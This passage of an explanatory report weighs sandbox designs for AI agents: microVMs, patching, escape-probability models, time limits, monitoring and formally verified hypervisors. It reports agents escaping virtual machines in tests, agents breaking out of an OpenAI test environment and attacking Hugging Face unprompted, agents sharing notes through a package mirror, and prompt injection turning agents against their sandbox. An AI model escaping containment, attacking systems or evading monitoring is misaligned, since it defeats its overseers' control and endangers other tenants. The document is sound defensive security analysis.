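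Edera, which sells a competing product, thinks the improvement is too small. Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* argues that Firecracker gives the guest fewer devices but the same access to KVM, which is part of the host's large general-purpose kernel. Dinaburg's test supports this argument, because kernel flaws played a part in most of the crashes and escapes. PwnEscape supports it too, even though the flaw was outside KVM. Edera instead uses a small hypervisor that guests call directly, and provides no emulated devices by default.

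Edera has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It reports that an earlier Trail of Bits assessment of its product found no high-priority problems, but that doesn't show the product would contain a capable agent told to escape. The company's hypervisor has also had far less public attention than KVM, so a shorter list of known flaws would be weak evidence that it is more secure.

Sandbox providers are more confident in microVMs. E2B argues that an attacker who exploits a flaw in its guest kernel still needs to escape from Firecracker. Vercel calls the microVM the standard way to run untrusted code, but adds that isolation also depends on network controls outside the guest. Firecracker's maintainers do not appear to have responded publicly to Dinaburg's test. The closest to a view from its creators is Marc Brooker's post *Agent Safety is a Box* (2026), which gives his own opinion and was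 published seven months before the test. Brooker co-wrote the 2020 Firecracker paper and now works on agent safety at AWS.

The providers' best argument is that most agents are doing ordinary work. An agent fixing a website has no reason to spend 12 hours looking for flaws in KVM. A provider can also usually repair a flaw before anyone uses it against customers, as apparently happened with PwnEscape.

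However, ordinary agent code is harder to trust than it used to be. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July attacked Hugging Face without being told to, though they were taking a security test at the time. Prompt injection can also make an ordinary agent attack its sandbox. As models improve, more agents doing routine work will be able to carry out such an attack.

### Whether defenders can run out of flaws to fix

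Any single version of a program has a limited number of flaws, so models that find flaws could eventually help developers remove most of them. Vercel argues that defenders currently have the advantage of moving first but won't keep it forever.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, is the best evidence that this could work at a large scale. In one run, OpenAI's automated system, which used an unreleased model for security work, confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that let an ordinary program gain root and wrote a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that this is about $1,280 per flaw.

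An attacker in a guest could use these flaws against the host only after taking over the VMM, so they are not virtual machine escapes. Fixing them would strengthen the layer behind Firecracker more than Firecracker itself.

The low price also helps attackers. An attacker may need only one or two flaws, so a defender has to find and fix nearly all of them. Defenders can still have the advantage because each fix benefits everyone who uses Linux, and an attacker's flaw becomes worthless once a defender finds it too.

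By June 2026, the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to patching them, according to The Hacker News (2026). In the first week of Patch the Planet, a project to help the maintainers of open-source software, engineers and AI models found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects and proposed 64 code changes, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Maintainers had to separate real flaws from plausible but mistaken reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that discovery alone does not protect users, so the project's security engineers review findings before maintainers receive them.

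Some of the flaws in Dinaburg's test remained on his host even though fixes existed. Nobody had labeled them as security fixes, so Debian had not included them.

Comparing two separate searches of the same code gives an estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams each find 900 flaws, and 600 of those are on both lists. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about two-thirds of all flaws. If 900 is two-thirds of the total, the total would be about 1,350. The teams found 1,200 between them, so about 150 would remain.

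This estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same flaws, as two similar AI models might. OpenAI also reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, so flaws may remain even when the current model finds nothing new. Developers keep adding code too, and in 2022 they introduced the KVM flaw CVE-2026-99312 while fixing an earlier one. The number of flaws may well fall, but an operator can't assume it has reached zero.

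### An illustrative model of many sessions

Suppose each session in a sandbox has the same chance *p* of an escape, and sessions don't affect each other. One session passes without an escape with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* sessions all do so with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one escape is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

The numbers in this table illustrate the formula and are not estimates for any real product:

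| Chance of escape per session | 1,000 sessions | 100,000 sessions | 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A large service therefore needs a much smaller chance of escape per session than a small company does. A service that runs 10 million sessions a year needs a *p* of about 1 in a billion to keep the chance of an escape that year to at most 1%.

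It helps to split *p* into two parts:

*p* = (chance that the session tries to escape) × (chance that an attempt succeeds)

If 1 session in 10,000 tries to escape and 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds, *p* is 1 in 100 million. If every session belongs to an attacker, *p* rises to 1 in 10,000, even though the sandbox is just as strong. This explains how Dinaburg and the providers can reach different conclusions about the same product. Dinaburg told his agent to escape, while providers are mostly thinking of agents that never try.

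Tests can't show that *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is as low as a large service needs. If testers make *n* separate attempts and all fail, they can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Showing that *p* is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failed attempts. One failed attempt against Firecracker is consistent with almost any value of *p*.

#### Why a shared flaw changes the result

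The formula assumes that escapes from different sessions are independent. But thousands of microVMs may run on the same version of Linux, so a flaw that allows escape from one will probably allow escape from many.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 hostile sessions in a month. There is a 5% chance that its software has a flaw the attackers can use, and if it does, each session has a 50% chance of escaping. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance for each session is 2.5%. The table compares this with 1,000 independent sessions that each have a 2.5% chance:

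| | Independent sessions | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one escape in the month | Almost 100% | 5% |
| Average number of escapes | 25 | 25 |
| Number of escapes in a month that has any | About 25 | About 500 |

With a shared flaw, the formula greatly overstates the chance of any escape. It also doesn't show the risk of losing many sandboxes at once. In any month, the operator has a 95% chance of no escapes and a 5% chance of losing half its sandboxes. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

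A long record without escapes is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because repeated sessions on the same kernel are not independent tests, especially if nobody in them was trying to escape. PwnEscape, for example, persisted through years of ordinary use.

Attackers can also help each other, as OpenAI's agents did through their shared package mirror. An agent might take 12 hours to find the first escape, but another could repeat it in minutes with the first agent's notes. An operator who runs many copies of one capable model should stop them from communicating, or assume that one copy's discovery will soon reach the rest.

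### What further measures change

Some measures make an escape attempt less likely to succeed, and others limit the damage if one does. Operators who expect capable attackers need both, because they can't know how many undiscovered flaws remain.

Fast patching removes flaws that attackers can look up. It would have made a large difference in Dinaburg's test. The agent's first escape from QEMU used only flaws that already had fixes, and the newest kernel would not have had the flaws that crashed the host under Firecracker. Dinaburg now considers a rapidly updated Linux distribution a requirement. Patching doesn't remove undiscovered flaws, but attackers need more work to find those, which gives the operator more time to notice the attack.

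A virtual machine with fewer virtual devices gives the agent less code to search for flaws. In Dinaburg's test, the agent found a QEMU flaw that it could not use because he had turned off the virtual display. It also tried to get out through printing software on the host, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files a program may use, blocked it. Small restrictions like these can stop particular attacks, but the agent eventually found another way out.

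Removing code from the VMM can also move the risk elsewhere. Firecracker doesn't use the networking library whose flaws helped Dinaburg's agent, but it relies on the host kernel's networking code, which contained PwnEscape.

Fresh microVMs and time limits reduce how much an agent can build on earlier work. If an agent needs eight hours to develop an escape, but its microVM ends after one hour and it keeps no notes, even a hundred sessions may not be enough. However, an agent can often save notes in the project it is working on. A human attacker can also develop an exploit on another computer and use the sandbox only to run it. Time limits are therefore more useful against an agent that turns hostile during its work than against an attacker who arrives prepared. Dinaburg recommends both measures, along with logging and active monitoring.

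Monitoring can make time limits more effective. An agent that crashes its guest or host several times while developing an exploit gives the operator a clear warning. The operator should stop the agent and investigate before starting it again, because an automatic restart would give it another attempt.

Dedicated hosts limit what an attacker can reach after an escape, but they don't make an escape less likely. If an escape on a server shared by 200 tenants would expose all their data, the same escape on a single-tenant server would expose only that tenant's own work. The operator can run many of one tenant's microVMs on the same server, but a tenant with only a few would leave most of it unused.

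A dedicated host protects other systems only if it has little access to them. If the proxy that adds access tokens runs on the same host, an attacker who escapes the virtual machine gets the tokens. The operator can run the proxy on another machine, keep administrators' login keys off the host, and enforce the network rules outside the host too. The attacker would then control a server with almost nothing of value and would still need another flaw to reach other systems. Dedicated hosts also remove most side channels between tenants.

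### Hypervisors with mathematical proofs

*Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise specification. The proof covers every input and state that the specification includes, whereas a test checks one input at a time. Formal verification could therefore provide a kind of assurance that testing with any practical number of escape attempts cannot.

AWS applied this method to the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small part of the hypervisor that separates its rented virtual servers from each other. Mulligan (2025) described the engine to researchers in December 2025 in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, and AWS has since put it on all its virtual servers with Graviton5 processors. According to PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, AWS engineers wrote the engine in Rust and did their proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking them.

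The rest of the hypervisor can reach a virtual machine's memory, processor registers and devices only through the engine. This limits how much code AWS has to verify. In Linux, by contrast, KVM and the networking code run in one kernel with access to all of the host's memory, so a mistake in packet handling could expose much of that memory.

Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists what AWS proved:

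- No unauthorized party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Each verified *hypercall*, a request to the engine, does what its specification requires.
- The code never encounters run-time errors.
- The code has no memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

The proofs currently cover the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. AWS plans to extend them to the engine's other major components and to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. The proofs also rely on, among other things, the Rust compiler and the hardware working correctly, so a flaw in the processor could still break the isolation.

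A specification can also omit something important. For example, a proof that one guest never reads another's memory doesn't by itself rule out that guest learning a secret from how long operations take. Outside inspection matters partly because reviewers can check what the theorems state.

None of this verifies KVM or Firecracker, so the proofs don't cover the boundary between microVMs that share one rented server. They don't apply at all to bare-metal servers like the ones Vercel uses. To benefit fully, a company would have to give each tenant a separate Graviton5 virtual server. The company would lose much of the low cost and fast startup that make microVMs attractive, but this could still be worthwhile for a few high-risk jobs.

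### Matching the arrangement to the threat

Most coding agents fall between a hostile tenant and a model told to escape. They may be able to find flaws, but they usually have no reason to look for them. Giving each agent a dedicated server would be too expensive for most services. A well-maintained microVM on a shared host is a reasonable choice if the data on the host is not especially valuable and the operator watches for crashes and unusual activity.

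The balance changes when someone asks a capable model to do security research, removes its safeguards, or places it near data that would be very costly to lose. In those cases, the operator should plan for an escape:

| Threat | Adequate arrangement | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code that isn't trying to escape | Any well-maintained sandbox with limits on memory and processor time, a copy of the files it needs, and no unnecessary credentials | The code damages something it has permission to change |
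| A hostile tenant | A microVM with few devices, Firecracker's jailer or an equivalent, a promptly updated host, nested virtualization off, side-channel protections and egress control; a dedicated host for especially valuable data | An unknown flaw in the host kernel exposes every tenant on the server |
| An AI agent that can find flaws and may try to escape | The same protections, with a fresh microVM for each task, on a dedicated host that holds no valuable secrets and can reach no important systems; a time limit, and monitoring that stops the agent after a crash | The agent takes over the host and finds another flaw in the few services the host can reach |
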